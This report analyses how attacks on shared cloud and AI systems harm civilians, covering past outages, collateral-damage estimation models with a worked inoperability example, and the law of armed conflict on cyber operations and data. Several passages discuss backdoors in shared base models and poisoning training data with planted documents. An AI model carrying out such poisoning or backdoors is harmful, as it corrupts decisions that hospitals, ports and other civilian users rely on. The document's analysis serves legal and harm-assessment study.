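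The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, Ring doorbells and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank and the tax authority. Some of these customers were far from Virginia, but parts of Amazon's worldwide service depended on that region, so even a customer whose own servers ran in Europe could have trouble. One missing address in Virginia caused trouble on several continents, whereas the disruption after drones burnt buildings in the Gulf remained mostly regional.

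### Outages of AI providers

On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of the servers on which OpenAI runs its models. At the worst point, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT and about 25% of requests to OpenAI's models from other companies' products failed. The failures continued for more than ten hours. A hospital or bank whose software used one of those models could have lost a function without its patients or customers knowing that OpenAI was involved.

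On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up internet traffic for both services. The AI models themselves had not failed. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed across Cloudflare's network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were back to normal after about six.

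In this accident, bad data reached an AI component and caused an outage instead of wrong answers. Using a second AI provider, the most obvious fallback, might not have helped, because a firm that paid for Claude in case ChatGPT failed could have lost both.

When one AI service fails, the alternatives need spare capacity to take on its users. Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity also had trouble on 4 June 2024, the day of a long ChatGPT outage. Some observers suspected that displaced ChatGPT users had overloaded them, but this remains a guess.

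Little is known about what people do when an AI service fails. Providers publish how many requests failed, but that number doesn't show whether a user waited an hour to write an email or missed something urgent. Bank customer numbers give a rough idea of how many people depend on a service. By the end of 2025, about 93% of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's customers had registered for its mobile or internet banking, and more than 1.5 million users have since moved to a new app that uses AI. The National reports that the bank's app had problems for about a week in the summer of 2026, while branches, cash machines and card payments kept working. The bank has not said that AI caused the fault.

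That fallback works because the bank still has branches and staff who know how to use the older systems. A hospital that uses AI to put urgent scans first can go back to reading scans in order of arrival, but the urgent ones may then wait longer. If the hospital has also cut the number of radiologists, all scans will wait longer.

### What people in Ukraine experienced

Company reports seldom describe how an outage affects individuals. For *It's like an explosion*, Kulyk, Kickbusch and Mayer (2025) interviewed five people in Kyiv about Russian cyber operations. Much of what the interviewees described followed the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which left millions of people without a phone signal or mobile internet for days.

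During an outage, one woman could not arrange medical care for a sick relative. The relative went about three days without a change of bandages and got worse, until the woman had to consider surgery for them. Surgery and recovery could have taken far longer than the outage, so the length of the outage is a poor measure of the harm the patient faced.

Another interviewee, a government employee, said some areas had no air raid alerts because there was no connection. People also could not get into bank accounts that required a code sent by phone, even though the banks were working. A list of services that share Kyivstar's network might include the alerts but could easily miss the banks, because the dependence is in how customers log in.

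People got around the outage by buying SIM cards from other operators, making calls over the internet and borrowing phones from strangers. Doctors told one interviewee that old land lines had saved the situation, and the phones rang constantly. Another interviewee described being unable to call her mother. The interviewees wanted to know how long the outage would last and what to do in the meantime.

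Five interviews cannot show how common any of this was. The researchers found the participants through personal contacts, three of the five worked for the government, and all of them lived in the capital, where alternatives are probably easier to find than in a village near the front. Some of the other harms the participants described came from physical damage to networks or from censorship under occupation. The participants also believed that many of the attacks were meant to cause panic and distrust, so the harm may have been intended. The interviews are still useful for estimating harm, because a patient who can't reach a doctor suffers in the same way whatever the attacker intended, but they provide little evidence about unintended harm specifically.

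### What made the harm larger or smaller

| Case | When the core service returned | What took longest |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Heritage Valley, 2017 | About a week for clinical systems | Almost a month for administrative systems |
| Viasat, 2022 | Within days for the network | Nearly two months for most of the German turbines' remote links |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty update | About ten days for nearly all computers |
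| Amazon in Virginia, 2025 | Under three hours for the original fault | About 15 hours for full service |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Days for many customers who moved; more than six months for the sites | Permanent loss of some data |

The number of separate control layers strongly affected how far an outage spread. The Viasat attackers disabled modems across Europe through one management system, but government customers whom Viasat managed separately on the same satellite kept their service. An assessor could not have predicted this from knowing only that the army and a wind farm shared a satellite. Recovery took longest when the fault left machines unable to receive a repair over the network, as with the modems and many of the Windows computers.

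Spare capacity mattered most when many customers moved at the same time. It was scarce in the Gulf and plentiful abroad, but some customers could not use capacity abroad. UAE rules require banks to keep customer data in the country, and the central bank had to relax them temporarily. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers are responsible for their own remote backups, so a small clinic that assumed Amazon kept a copy elsewhere could have lost all its data.

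Moving customers early also reduced the harm. Iranian media later claimed that missiles had destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, but Morales, in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, found no apparent effect on Amazon's services because the company had already moved its customers. A prediction based on the March figures would have greatly overestimated the strike's effect.

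Manual work helped where staff could do enough of it. Maersk's employees moved most of the usual cargo without their normal systems, but Delta had too many crew changes to sort out by hand. The turbines needed no manual work at first because they could run without their remote link. An AI service that makes thousands of decisions an hour may be closer to Delta's case, since a few people working on paper can't make that many decisions.

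The time of day affected how many machines failed and how many people noticed. The CrowdStrike update went out at 04:09 Universal Time, which was early afternoon in Sydney and around midnight in New York. The update did not affect computers that stayed off until CrowdStrike withdrew it, so many American offices probably fared better than Australian ones. Hospitals and airports lacked this protection because they operate around the clock. The Virginia outage began just before 3 a.m. on the US east coast, but it was nearly 8 a.m. in London, when British customers were starting to check their bank accounts.

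## Estimating the civilian harm before an operation

Before an operation, a planner has to forecast who would suffer and how severely, how likely the harm is, how long it would last and how far from the target it would reach. For the hospital in the earlier example, a usable forecast might be "a 30% chance that about 40 patients a day miss appointments for three days, all in the same city". A forecast such as "possible disruption to health services" is close to useless, because nobody can weigh it against anything or check it afterwards.

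### Why distance works for bombs

People close to a bomb's explosion are more likely to be hit and tend to be hurt more badly, so a planner who knows the weapon and the target's position can estimate the harm by drawing circles on a map and counting the people inside them. Larsson notes that this method is so well established that the US armed forces teach and certify it in a five-day course.

Distance from the target is much less useful for estimating civilian harm when a bomb is aimed at infrastructure. A circle drawn around a substation includes its staff but misses the patients across town whose hospital runs on its electricity. Attacks on shared AI systems pose the same problem, because most of the people they harm depend on a service that fails, and those people may live anywhere.

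| What the planner needs to know | Bomb on an army headquarters | Shutdown of a shared cloud region | Backdoor in a shared base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | People near the explosion | Customers whose work runs there, and the people who rely on them | Users of any copy made after the tampering |
| How severely | Less with distance | Depends on how well each customer copes without the service | Depends on the decisions people base on the model |
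| How likely | Depends mainly on the weapon and the distance | Depends on whether fallbacks work | Depends on whether the fault survives adaptation and the trigger appears |
| How long | Deaths and some injuries are permanent | Until the servers return and staff clear the backlog | Until someone finds the fault and replaces the model |
| How far | The weapon's range of effect | Wherever the customers' users are | Wherever the copies are |

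Every row needs its own evidence for the last two columns, and the hospital, the cloud provider or the enemy holds much of it.

Opinions differ on how much of the conventional procedure carries over to cyber operations. In the ordinary targeting cycle, armed forces choose targets, attack them and review the results. Ducheine and van Haaster (2014) considered this cycle suitable in principle, but thought that collateral damage would need special attention. According to declassified documents that Larsson cites, US Cyber Command considered the cycle but rejected it in 2016 because it suited lethal effects better than non-lethal ones. Larsson has no doubt that armed forces also have classified methods, so the published ones may not be the best.

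### The Maathuis and Cools model

Maathuis and Cools designed their 2025 model specifically for attacks on AI systems. It is an ontology, which is a structured vocabulary that software can check and draw conclusions from. They define it as four sets:

model = (C, A, R, I)

C contains the classes, or kinds of thing. A contains the attributes of those things, R the relationships between them, and I the individual things in a particular case. For example, "disruption of a civilian digital system" is a class, and the failure of one hospital's scheduling software would be an individual in that class. Four broad classes contain most of the others:

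- *TargetAISystem* describes the target. Planners record whether it learned from data, follows rules that people wrote or combines the two, and whether it advises people, supports other equipment or forms part of a weapon. They also describe components such as its datasets and its inference engine, the part that produces answers.
- *MilitaryOperation* covers the setting of the attack and the methods and measures for assessing its effects.
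- *TargetEngagement* covers the means of attack, which can be a cyber operation, electronic warfare or physical force.
- *Effect* covers both the military advantage and the collateral damage, including injuries to civilians, destruction of their data and disruption of their digital systems. It also has places for the level of damage the planners will tolerate and for steps to reduce it.

The attributes include the target's accuracy, whether it has defences and how much civilian data the attack would alter. The relationships between entries connect an attack to its effects, the target's links with civilian systems to collateral damage, and the assessment to the person responsible for it.

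Planners describe the expected harm by time, space and force. Time is how long the harm lasts, whether short, medium or long term. Space is where it occurs, from a local data centre to network nodes in other countries. Force is the type of effect, such as a service outage, corrupted data or physical destruction. Planners also estimate the probability of each harm and rate its severity, from negligible disruption to fatal or catastrophic destruction.

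Maathuis and Cools publish two formal rules:

1. If the target's data quality is at most 0.5 and the attack produces collateral damage, the software classes the decision as carrying a collateral damage risk.
2. If the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe", the decision must include a way to reduce the damage.

In an invented case that demonstrates the rules, a state finds an AI decision-support system in an enemy command network and prepares malware to degrade it. The system shares computing with a public platform for coordinating emergency responses, and hospitals use the same data infrastructure. The enemy has labelled its data poorly, so the attacker cannot reliably separate civilian datasets from military ones. Data quality scores 0.45, which triggers the first rule. The planners put the probability of collateral damage at 0.81 and its severity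 at "Severe", which triggers the second. The suggested remedy is to hold back the malware until the civilian systems can be temporarily disconnected from the target.

### What the scores depend on

The model's main strength is its record-keeping. A reviewer can see which entries triggered a rule and who was responsible for the assessment. Planners are also less likely to forget the target's civilian connections because they have to enter them.

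The model does not calculate the probabilities, however. Someone has to enter the 0.81, and Maathuis and Cools do not derive it. Such a figure could come from multiplying a 90% chance that the hospital's data are on the target's servers by a 90% chance that malware on those servers would disrupt the hospital. If the first chance were 60%, the product would be 0.54 and the second rule would no longer require mitigation. The result therefore depends on where the hospital's data are stored, which the attacker may be unable to check.

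Larsson made a similar criticism of an earlier machine-learning model. If an operator has to rate the potential damage as high, medium or low before the software runs, the operator has already made the important judgement. The output may look credible because the technology is advanced, even though a simple lookup table could have given the same answer.

The first rule applies only if someone has already recorded that the attack produces collateral damage, so it can't reveal damage the planners have overlooked. It also wouldn't apply to a target with well-labelled data, even if that target shared every server with a hospital.

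The second rule doesn't account for how many people are at risk. Suppose one attack has an 80% chance of cutting off emergency care for 100 people, and another has a 10% chance of cutting it off for 5,000. On average, the first would affect 80 people and the second 500. If planners rated both as "Severe", the rule would require mitigation only for the first. As published, the rule also applies only when the rating is exactly "Severe", so a worse rating would apparently not trigger it, which is presumably an oversight.

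The model also doesn't estimate how far the harm would spread. A planner has to determine that some other way and enter the result, such as "regional". Maathuis and Cools suggest that a rule could adjust the likelihood and severity of harm when the target shares computing with civilian services across a region, but they don't say by how much.

The model has been tried on this one fictional case, which tests whether the rules work as written but not whether the forecasts are accurate. The remedy in the case would also require the attacker to get somebody to disconnect the enemy's hospitals, and asking for this could warn the target.

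### Earlier methods for cyber operations

Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2019) had already proposed a five-phase procedure for cyber operations in general in *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, based partly on interviews with 18 military commanders. Planners identify the target and confirm that it is lawful, study its hardware, software and connections, and assess the military advantage. They then assess the unintended effects on civilians, allies and their own side, and look for ways to reduce them.

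Each civilian harm has a row in a table that lists its type, who or what it affects, and its duration, spread, severity and probability. Duration ranges from less than an hour to three years. The five levels of spread are the target itself, its network, the country, the region and the world. Probability is divided into bands of 25 percentage points. The "very high" band begins at 75%, which is also the threshold in the 2025 model's second rule.

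In the published test case, which is fictional, a state plants a flaw in an enemy's missile defence software. When the state fires a missile at a military headquarters, the flaw makes the enemy's interceptor destroy itself, probably near the edge of the capital. Nine military experts assessed the case in a group and another four in separate meetings. They rated the probability of civilian deaths or injuries as low to moderate, considered the collateral damage acceptable or tolerable, and advised going ahead. On the method's scale, "low to moderate" covers anything up to 50%, so two planners could both choose that rating even if one expected a 2% chance of civilian casualties and the other expected 50%.

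In *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) tried to calculate the probabilities. Their model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a target's defences might count as 0.7 weak and 0.3 strong. The first of its three layers estimates the attack's effects from 11 inputs, including the type of cyber weapon and whether the target is connected to civilian systems. The second sorts the effects into military advantage, collateral damage and harm to the attacker's own side or its allies. The third assesses whether the attack would be disproportionate.

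The first layer of this older model produces the probabilities, which the 2025 model leaves to the planner. However, it does so using if–then rules based on a small number of past incidents and the judgement of military experts. Under one rule, the model predicts no effect on civilian systems when, among other conditions, the target has no connection to them or to the internet. Outsiders find it very hard to establish whether such a connection exists when the target uses a shared cloud.

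Four experts tested the 2020 model on two fictional counter-terrorism operations, one against an armed drone and one against a cargo ship carrying chemical agents. The model's result matched the judgments of three experts on the drone and all four on the ship. But the same experts had supplied the inputs, so the agreement mainly shows that the model's rules resemble their reasoning.

Simpler questionnaires leave the same gap. One step in the method that Romanosky and Goldman propose is to state a new estimate of the range of effects on data and computing. Larsson points out that making this estimate would require a separate, much larger and more complex model.

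### Calculating how a failure spreads

Infrastructure researchers have a method that can supply part of the missing calculation. The economist Wassily Leontief modelled how a change in one industry affects the industries that trade with it. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, published in 2001, adapted his approach to failures in services such as electricity and transport. The result is the inoperability input-output model:

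q = Aq + c

Here q lists the inoperability of each service, which is the share of its normal output that it fails to deliver, from 0 (working fully) to 1 (stopped). The direct losses from the attack are in c. The entry aᵢⱼ in the dependence table A is the loss to service i if service j stops completely.

Suppose an attack removes 60% of the function of a cloud AI service. A hospital uses the service for scheduling, and a payments firm uses it to check transactions. The hospital takes payments through the firm, and the firm earns part of its income from hospital bills, so each also depends a little on the other:

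q₁ = 0.6 (cloud AI service)

q₂ = 0.3q₁ + 0.1q₃ (hospital scheduling)

q₃ = 0.5q₁ + 0.2q₂ (payments)

If the planner counts only the direct effects of the cloud failure, the hospital loses 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of its scheduling and the firm loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of its payments. But the firm's trouble then adds to the hospital's, and the hospital's adds to the firm's. Putting the third equation into the second gives:

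q₂ = 0.18 + 0.1(0.30 + 0.2q₂) = 0.21 + 0.02q₂

So q₂ = 0.21/0.98, or about 0.214, and q₃ = 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.214, or about 0.343. The feedback increases the hospital's loss by about a fifth and the firm's by about a seventh.

| Service | Direct effects only | With feedback | With feedback, after fallbacks halve both dependences on the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scheduling | 18% | 21.4% | 10.7% |
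| Payments | 30% | 34.3% | 17.1% |

In the last column, the hospital and the firm each have a fallback that halves their dependence on the cloud, to 0.15 and 0.25. This halves both final losses, because all the harm in the example starts with the cloud. If the hospital alone had a fallback, its loss would drop to about 12%, and the firm's would drop from 34.3% to 32.4%.

For larger systems, a computer can solve all the equations together. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) explains that the calculation settles on a final answer if A is stable, meaning that the knock-on losses shrink with each round. In this example, a loss that passes from the hospital to the firm and back returns at 2% of its original size, so later rounds soon add little.

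The planner still has to turn these fractions into harm to people. If the hospital schedules 200 appointments a day and the outage lasts three days, a 21.4% loss means about 129 missed appointments, compared with 108 from the direct effects alone. The planner can't tell from the equations which of those patients could safely wait.

Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, used a more detailed version to test how much backups help. They simulated an interdependent power grid and water network. When the grid lost 80% of its function, the water network initially lost 75%. An emergency generator at the water network's most critical point reduced that loss to 45%. The point was critical because its failure alone could stop the whole network. A planner who knew only the average dependence of water on electricity would have missed this.

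### What the linear model leaves out

In the basic model, doubling the cloud's loss doubles the losses of everyone who depends on it, but real services often have thresholds. A hospital might cope with a slow scheduling system by asking staff to work late, then have to cancel most surgeries once the system falls below a certain speed.

Clavijo Mesa and colleagues compared the basic model, in which the water network's dependence on the power grid is fixed, with one in which the dependence changes as the damage grows. When the grid had lost 80% of its function, both models put the water network's loss at 74%. When the grid had lost 50%, the basic model put it at 47% and the other at only 19%. A planner who relied on the basic model might therefore reject a limited attack because of harm that backups would have prevented. If the fixed dependence were based on minor failures instead, the planner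 could underestimate the harm from a major one.

The basic model can produce impossible results. In a smaller example from the same study, the first service loses 60% of its output if the second stops, and the second loses 30% if the first stops. With feedback between them, a direct loss of 80% in the second service grows to 98%, and a direct loss of 90% would grow to about 110%.

The equation also has no clock. The dynamic version, which follows the losses over time, is:

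q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

K sets how quickly each service moves towards its final loss. Suppose the cloud is down by 60% from the start and the hospital and the payments firm each close half of the remaining gap every hour. The hospital has then lost 9% of its scheduling after one hour and about 14% after two, so a short outage wouldn't cause the full 21.4%. But K also sets how quickly a service recovers. Hospitals can lose a system in seconds and need weeks to clear the backlog, which a single rate can't represent.

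The biggest gap in inoperability estimates for AI is that they miss corrupted services that keep running. If a poisoned model puts a hospital's waiting list in the wrong order, the scheduling system still delivers its normal output, so its inoperability is 0. A planner could count the share of wrong answers as lost output, but staff who would switch to paper if the screen went blank will follow a wrong list that looks plausible. The planner would also need to estimate how many decisions people would make from the wrong answers before anyone noticed.

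The model also doesn't account for customers switching to another supplier. Computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how buyers and sellers respond to a shortage, can include this substitution and other nonlinear effects, according to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022).

Finally, the dependences in A have to be estimated from data. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (2005) lists as an advantage that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes data to support Leontief's approach. These data describe whole sectors, so they can't show what would happen if one cloud region failed. They also record spending, which can be a poor guide to dependence because a hospital may pay very little for scheduling software that it can't work without. *Return of the inoperability* (Okuyama and Yu, 2019) reports that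 some economists regard the inoperability model as a straightforward use of Leontief's original, but that dispute is about originality and doesn't affect the worked example.

### Failures that nobody listed

All these methods require planners to list the important connections first. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, implies that the list will always be incomplete for some systems. The parts of these systems interact in ways that even their designers cannot fully anticipate. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one part's failure quickly affects others because there is little slack and no easy way to isolate the failed part. In such a system, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident that nobody predicted.

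Cloud services often have both features. In the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, one oversized file cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude. A planner could have listed Cloudflare as a shared supplier but would probably not have considered the size of that file. The file was part of a protective feature, and Perrow also argued that added safeguards make a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail.

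Perrow's critics pointed to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, so careful management evidently helps. An attacker can rely on it less, because the system's managers are on the other side and the attacker is trying to make part of the system fail.

It is unclear how often cyber operations have caused serious unintended harm. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, operational experience suggests that unintended effects have remained limited, even though NotPetya reportedly harmed Russia itself. The political scientist Joshua Rovner likewise concluded, from research with Tyler Moore, that fear of extensive and lasting collateral damage need not deter officials. A reply in War on the Rocks objected that the numbers are incomplete because much of the field is hidden from public view. Past cases are also a weak guide to attacks on shared AI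 systems, because few of them involved one.

Even if Perrow is right, a planner can still use ranges. Suppose the planner in the worked example knows only that the hospital's dependence on the cloud is between 0.1 and 0.6. The hospital's loss would then be between about 9% and 40%. If the planner would call off the attack for a loss above 25%, the planner needs to find out whether the dependence is above about 0.36. If the limit were 45%, the uncertainty would not affect the decision, at least as far as the listed connections go.

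Estimating the worst case can also help planners. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) describes a way to search for the combination of failures that would most damage a network's service. A planner could use it to check whether losing a data centre and a substation together would be far worse than losing either alone. The search covers only the assets in the model, so the true worst case may be worse.

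If a planner can't set a believable upper limit on the civilian harm, that is a reason to choose another method or target. The military experts who assessed the missile defence case for Maathuis and colleagues agreed unanimously that planners should not consider attacking a target they have too little information about.

### AI tools for predicting effects on infrastructure

Geairon argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI decision-support systems make indirect harm to civilians easier to foresee. Geairon's example is a substation that serves both military and civilian users. In a traditional assessment, planners might recognise that a power cut could affect hospitals but have little idea how long it would last. Software that models the grid's load and simulates different failures could estimate the length of the cut, map the areas without electricity and project the effects on water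 supplies and hospitals.

The evidence for this comes mainly from civilian work. Energy companies and disaster planners use similar tools to anticipate cascading failures, but, as Geairon acknowledges, little has been published about military uses. Civilian operators can also measure their own networks and get data from their customers. Without that access, an attacker may have to estimate the load on a substation from satellite images.

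Geairon expects such tools to narrow the range of possibilities but not to remove uncertainty, and warns that their scores can seem more precise than they are. Wartime data are often partial and out of date, and may omit improvised repairs or the informal routes that aid workers use. If a clinic's patients arrive by a road missing from the database, the software won't show that an attack would cut them off. Slow harms, such as the long closure of a school, are hard to measure and therefore easy to underestimate. People may still defer to the software because its output looks scientific. This could affect the legal judgement, since commanders have to weigh the harm they can reasonably foresee.

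Some researchers want to give AI a larger role. Maathuis and Cools plan to use language models to generate scenarios for their model and reinforcement learning to refine its assessments. Maathuis (2026) criticises existing approaches for often treating proportionality as a fixed threshold, even though harm and advantage both change during a campaign. The 2025 model's 0.75 rule is open to much the same criticism. In another conference paper, Maathuis (2026) calls it essential to design AI agents that can systematically weigh collateral damage against the expected military advantage.

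Language models could help by suggesting connections that planners have missed, because a person can check each suggestion. Relying on the models for probabilities would be much riskier. A generated scenario can be detailed and convincing without being likely, and generating a thousand of them would not correct a wrong assumption they all share, such as one about a hospital's servers.

Training such tools is also difficult. Much of the relevant data is secret, so outsiders can't check the results. Larsson warns that a system trained on past military decisions may repeat their biases. Systems that can explain their reasoning are easier to review but tend to be less accurate, and even the best can't reliably explain every case. Larsson also proposes that national policy require an estimate of collateral damage after every cyber operation. Armed forces that kept such records could check whether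 events they had rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

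## When the law treats the operation as an attack, and how civilian harm is weighed

Under the proportionality rule, expected civilian harm can make an operation disproportionate only if the operation is legally an "attack." A legal adviser therefore has to decide whether it is one before asking what counts as harm, whether the target is lawful, and how much harm is too much.

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but customary law binds every state and contains the same core rules. These rules apply only during an armed conflict and only to operations connected with it.

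### Whether the operation is an attack

Under Article 49 of the Protocol, an attack is an act of violence against the opposing side, whether offensive or defensive. Lawyers widely accept that an act can be violent because of its effects, so a typed command is an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or damage objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, counts indirect effects as well. Its *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* (2019) gives the example of a cyber operation on an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital and kills patients in intensive care.

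Some operations against AI would therefore count as attacks under any view of the law. For example, planners who corrupt a target-recognition model and expect it to mistake buses for troop carriers expect people to die. States disagree about whether an operation is an attack if it stops a system without hurting anyone or breaking anything.

Israel counts an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. Its position, as recorded in the Cyber Policy Portal, is that "mere loss or impairment of functionality to infrastructure would be insufficient". Israel argues that the legal term has always required physical damage, which is why nobody treated economic sanctions or certain kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. On that reasoning, much of the jamming in the Baltic and the Gulf would not be an attack unless the operators expected a crash. The entry *Attack (international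 humanitarian law)* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work for lawyers, lists Denmark and Peru as holding the same view.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study by an international group of experts, takes a similar view but defines damage more broadly. Most of its experts thought that a loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. The Viasat operation would meet this test if the modems could be restored only by replacing hardware, but an operation that disabled a cloud region until it was restarted would not.

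The ICRC considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network to be an attack, whatever the means. France and Costa Rica treat an operation as an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Germany also rejects the view that an attack requires physical damage, and it counts harm to the information stored on a system.

A few positions are based on how serious the disruption is for society. Pakistan's position covers attempts to delete, destroy or manipulate data that critical infrastructure needs to run smoothly. Hamdan, Al-Rai and Khater argue in *Cyber Military Operations under International Humanitarian Law* (2026) for a definition based on lost operational capacity and harm to civilians, including indirect harm. This approach overlaps with the loss-of-function view, but the two can classify the same operation differently. Disabling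 one unimportant office computer would fit the ICRC's wording but not meet a test of seriousness. Corrupting a power grid's data might meet Pakistan's test even if the grid kept running.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026) classified the published national positions in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Of the 24 states that mention the notion of attack, they class six as restrictive and 12 as expansive, and the other six do not elaborate or want further study. Most of the world's states have taken no position. The classes are rough. Britain and Australia, for example, compare cyber operations with physical attacks but do not explicitly say that a loss of function can never qualify as an attack. New Zealand counts loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this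 to mean permanent loss and so put New Zealand in the restrictive group, while the Toolkit lists it among the states that accept loss of function.

The main argument for the wider reading is that, if only physical harm counts, a belligerent could shut down a civilian banking network without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects. The ICRC finds that hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. The argument for the narrower reading is based on the word "violence" and on what states have historically accepted.

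All these legal tests fit outages better than corruption. A planning tool with a backdoor still runs and passes its software tests. Once it starts giving false routes, a lawyer could argue that it no longer provides its service, but that is harder to argue while the backdoor is dormant. Germany's reference to stored information may fit poisoning best. None of the national positions that Biggio and Kastelic describe deals with poisoned training data.

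#### What protection remains below the threshold

In all military operations, including those that are not attacks, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, must respect and protect medical services, and may not render useless the objects a population needs to survive, such as drinking water installations.

It is less clear whether the law allows an operation below the threshold to target a civilian object. Article 48 of the Protocol requires parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. But some lawyers doubt that this wording reflects customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent on this point. They apply the principle of distinction to such operations in their general account, but only constant care and the special protections in their worked scenario.

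When an operation does not count as an attack, the main protection civilians lose is the proportionality rule. Constant care is a duty to pay attention and reduce harm, but it sets no express limit on harm beyond which a commander must call off the operation.

States are still discussing these questions. In *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (Zhou, 2026), an ICRC legal adviser describes a draft document on digital operations, published on 1 April. A group of states and the ICRC hoped to finish it by the end of the year. In July, the ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) urged states to concentrate on operations that cause non-physical damage, so the central disagreement was still unresolved. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced wider guidance in November, ahead of a conference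 in Jordan in December.

### Whether data is an object

The law protects civilian "objects", so the status of data decides whether deleting or altering a civilian file can break the rules by itself.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an object, "at least in the current state of the law". They relied on the ordinary meaning of "object" and on a 1987 ICRC commentary that describes an object as something visible and tangible. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, has defended this reading. One of his objections to treating data as an object is that altering even trivial civilian data could then become an unlawful attack. He has suggested instead that states agree, as a matter of policy, not to interfere with essential civilian services. On the Tallinn view, an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably injures people or damages physical things.

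The legal scholar Kubo Mačák reads the 1987 commentary differently. He argues that it was meant to distinguish a thing from an aim, since "objective" can mean either, and not to settle the status of computer files. He also argues that the meaning of a treaty term can evolve. The ICRC argues more simply that a tax record should not lose protection just because an office has moved it from a filing cabinet to a server. It wants protection for essential civilian data, such as medical files, bank accounts and election records, and points out that deleting them could hurt civilians more than destroying physical objects.

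Robert McLaughlin, a professor of military law, agrees with Mačák in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective*. He adds a military reason for treating data as an object, which is that an opponent could then lawfully target a digital weapons log that is plainly useful to an army.

Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Israel and Denmark say it is not, seven say it is, and two are undecided.

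#### A poisoned civilian dataset

Suppose an opponent alters the map dataset that a port uses to direct lorries. On the Tallinn view, the dataset has no protection of its own. The operation is an attack only if the opponent can expect the false maps to cause something like a fatal crash. Lorries queuing at the wrong gates would not be enough. On Mačák's view, the dataset is a civilian object, so deliberately corrupting it is prohibited unless it has become a military objective. The ICRC's answer depends partly on whether port maps are "essential". They are not among its examples, but there would be a good case for counting them as essential if the port brought in most of the country's food.

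The answer may also depend on the kind of data. Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop that discussed a distinction between "process data", which makes a machine work, and "content data", which the machine works on. An AI model is process data, and its training data is content data. If only process data counts as an object, the law would protect a finished model but not its training data, even though corrupting that data can corrupt the model. Participants also found it impractical to decide which data is essential and when it stops being essential.

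Much poisoning adds new data without tampering with anyone's existing files. For example, an opponent posts 250 misleading documents online, a developer collects them, and the developer's own training software changes the model. A supporter of the broad view could argue that the model is the damaged object and that the opponent foresaw the damage, but this stretches the idea of an attack further than counting the alteration of the port's maps as one. The ICRC's phrase "deleting or tampering" does not obviously cover this kind of poisoning.

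### Whether the shared system is a military objective

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss offers a definite military advantage. The most detailed application of these tests to commercial computing is Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, and Schmitt published it after Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026.

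They set a fairly low bar for the contribution. A data centre that stores intelligence or runs military AI would meet it. But the particular building must do such work now or in the future, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. The advantage from attacking it must be more than speculative. Backup copies elsewhere reduce that advantage but do not remove it. The reduction matters when commanders weigh the advantage against civilian harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) similarly treats backup arrangements as irrelevant to whether the advantage is definite.

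Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre could be targetable if it is currently training a model for military operations. The Indiana site where Anthropic built part of Claude would therefore not be targetable merely because US forces later used the model.

#### Doubt about how a data centre is used

The prevailing view is that commanders must treat an object that normally serves civilians as civilian if they still doubt its status after every feasible check. The US Defense Department's manual contains this presumption. Certainty is a matter of degree, so Klonowska and Schmitt ask how much doubt Iran had and whether that doubt made the strikes indiscriminate.

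Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish a site's military role before striking it, so Iran's stated aim of identifying that role could not justify the strikes. They also doubt that US forces kept sensitive data in the buildings, because Pentagon rules generally require contractors to store it in the United States or on US bases. If the sites had any military use, they think it was more likely running AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than storing such data. They conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no present or planned military use, but that too little is publicly known to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

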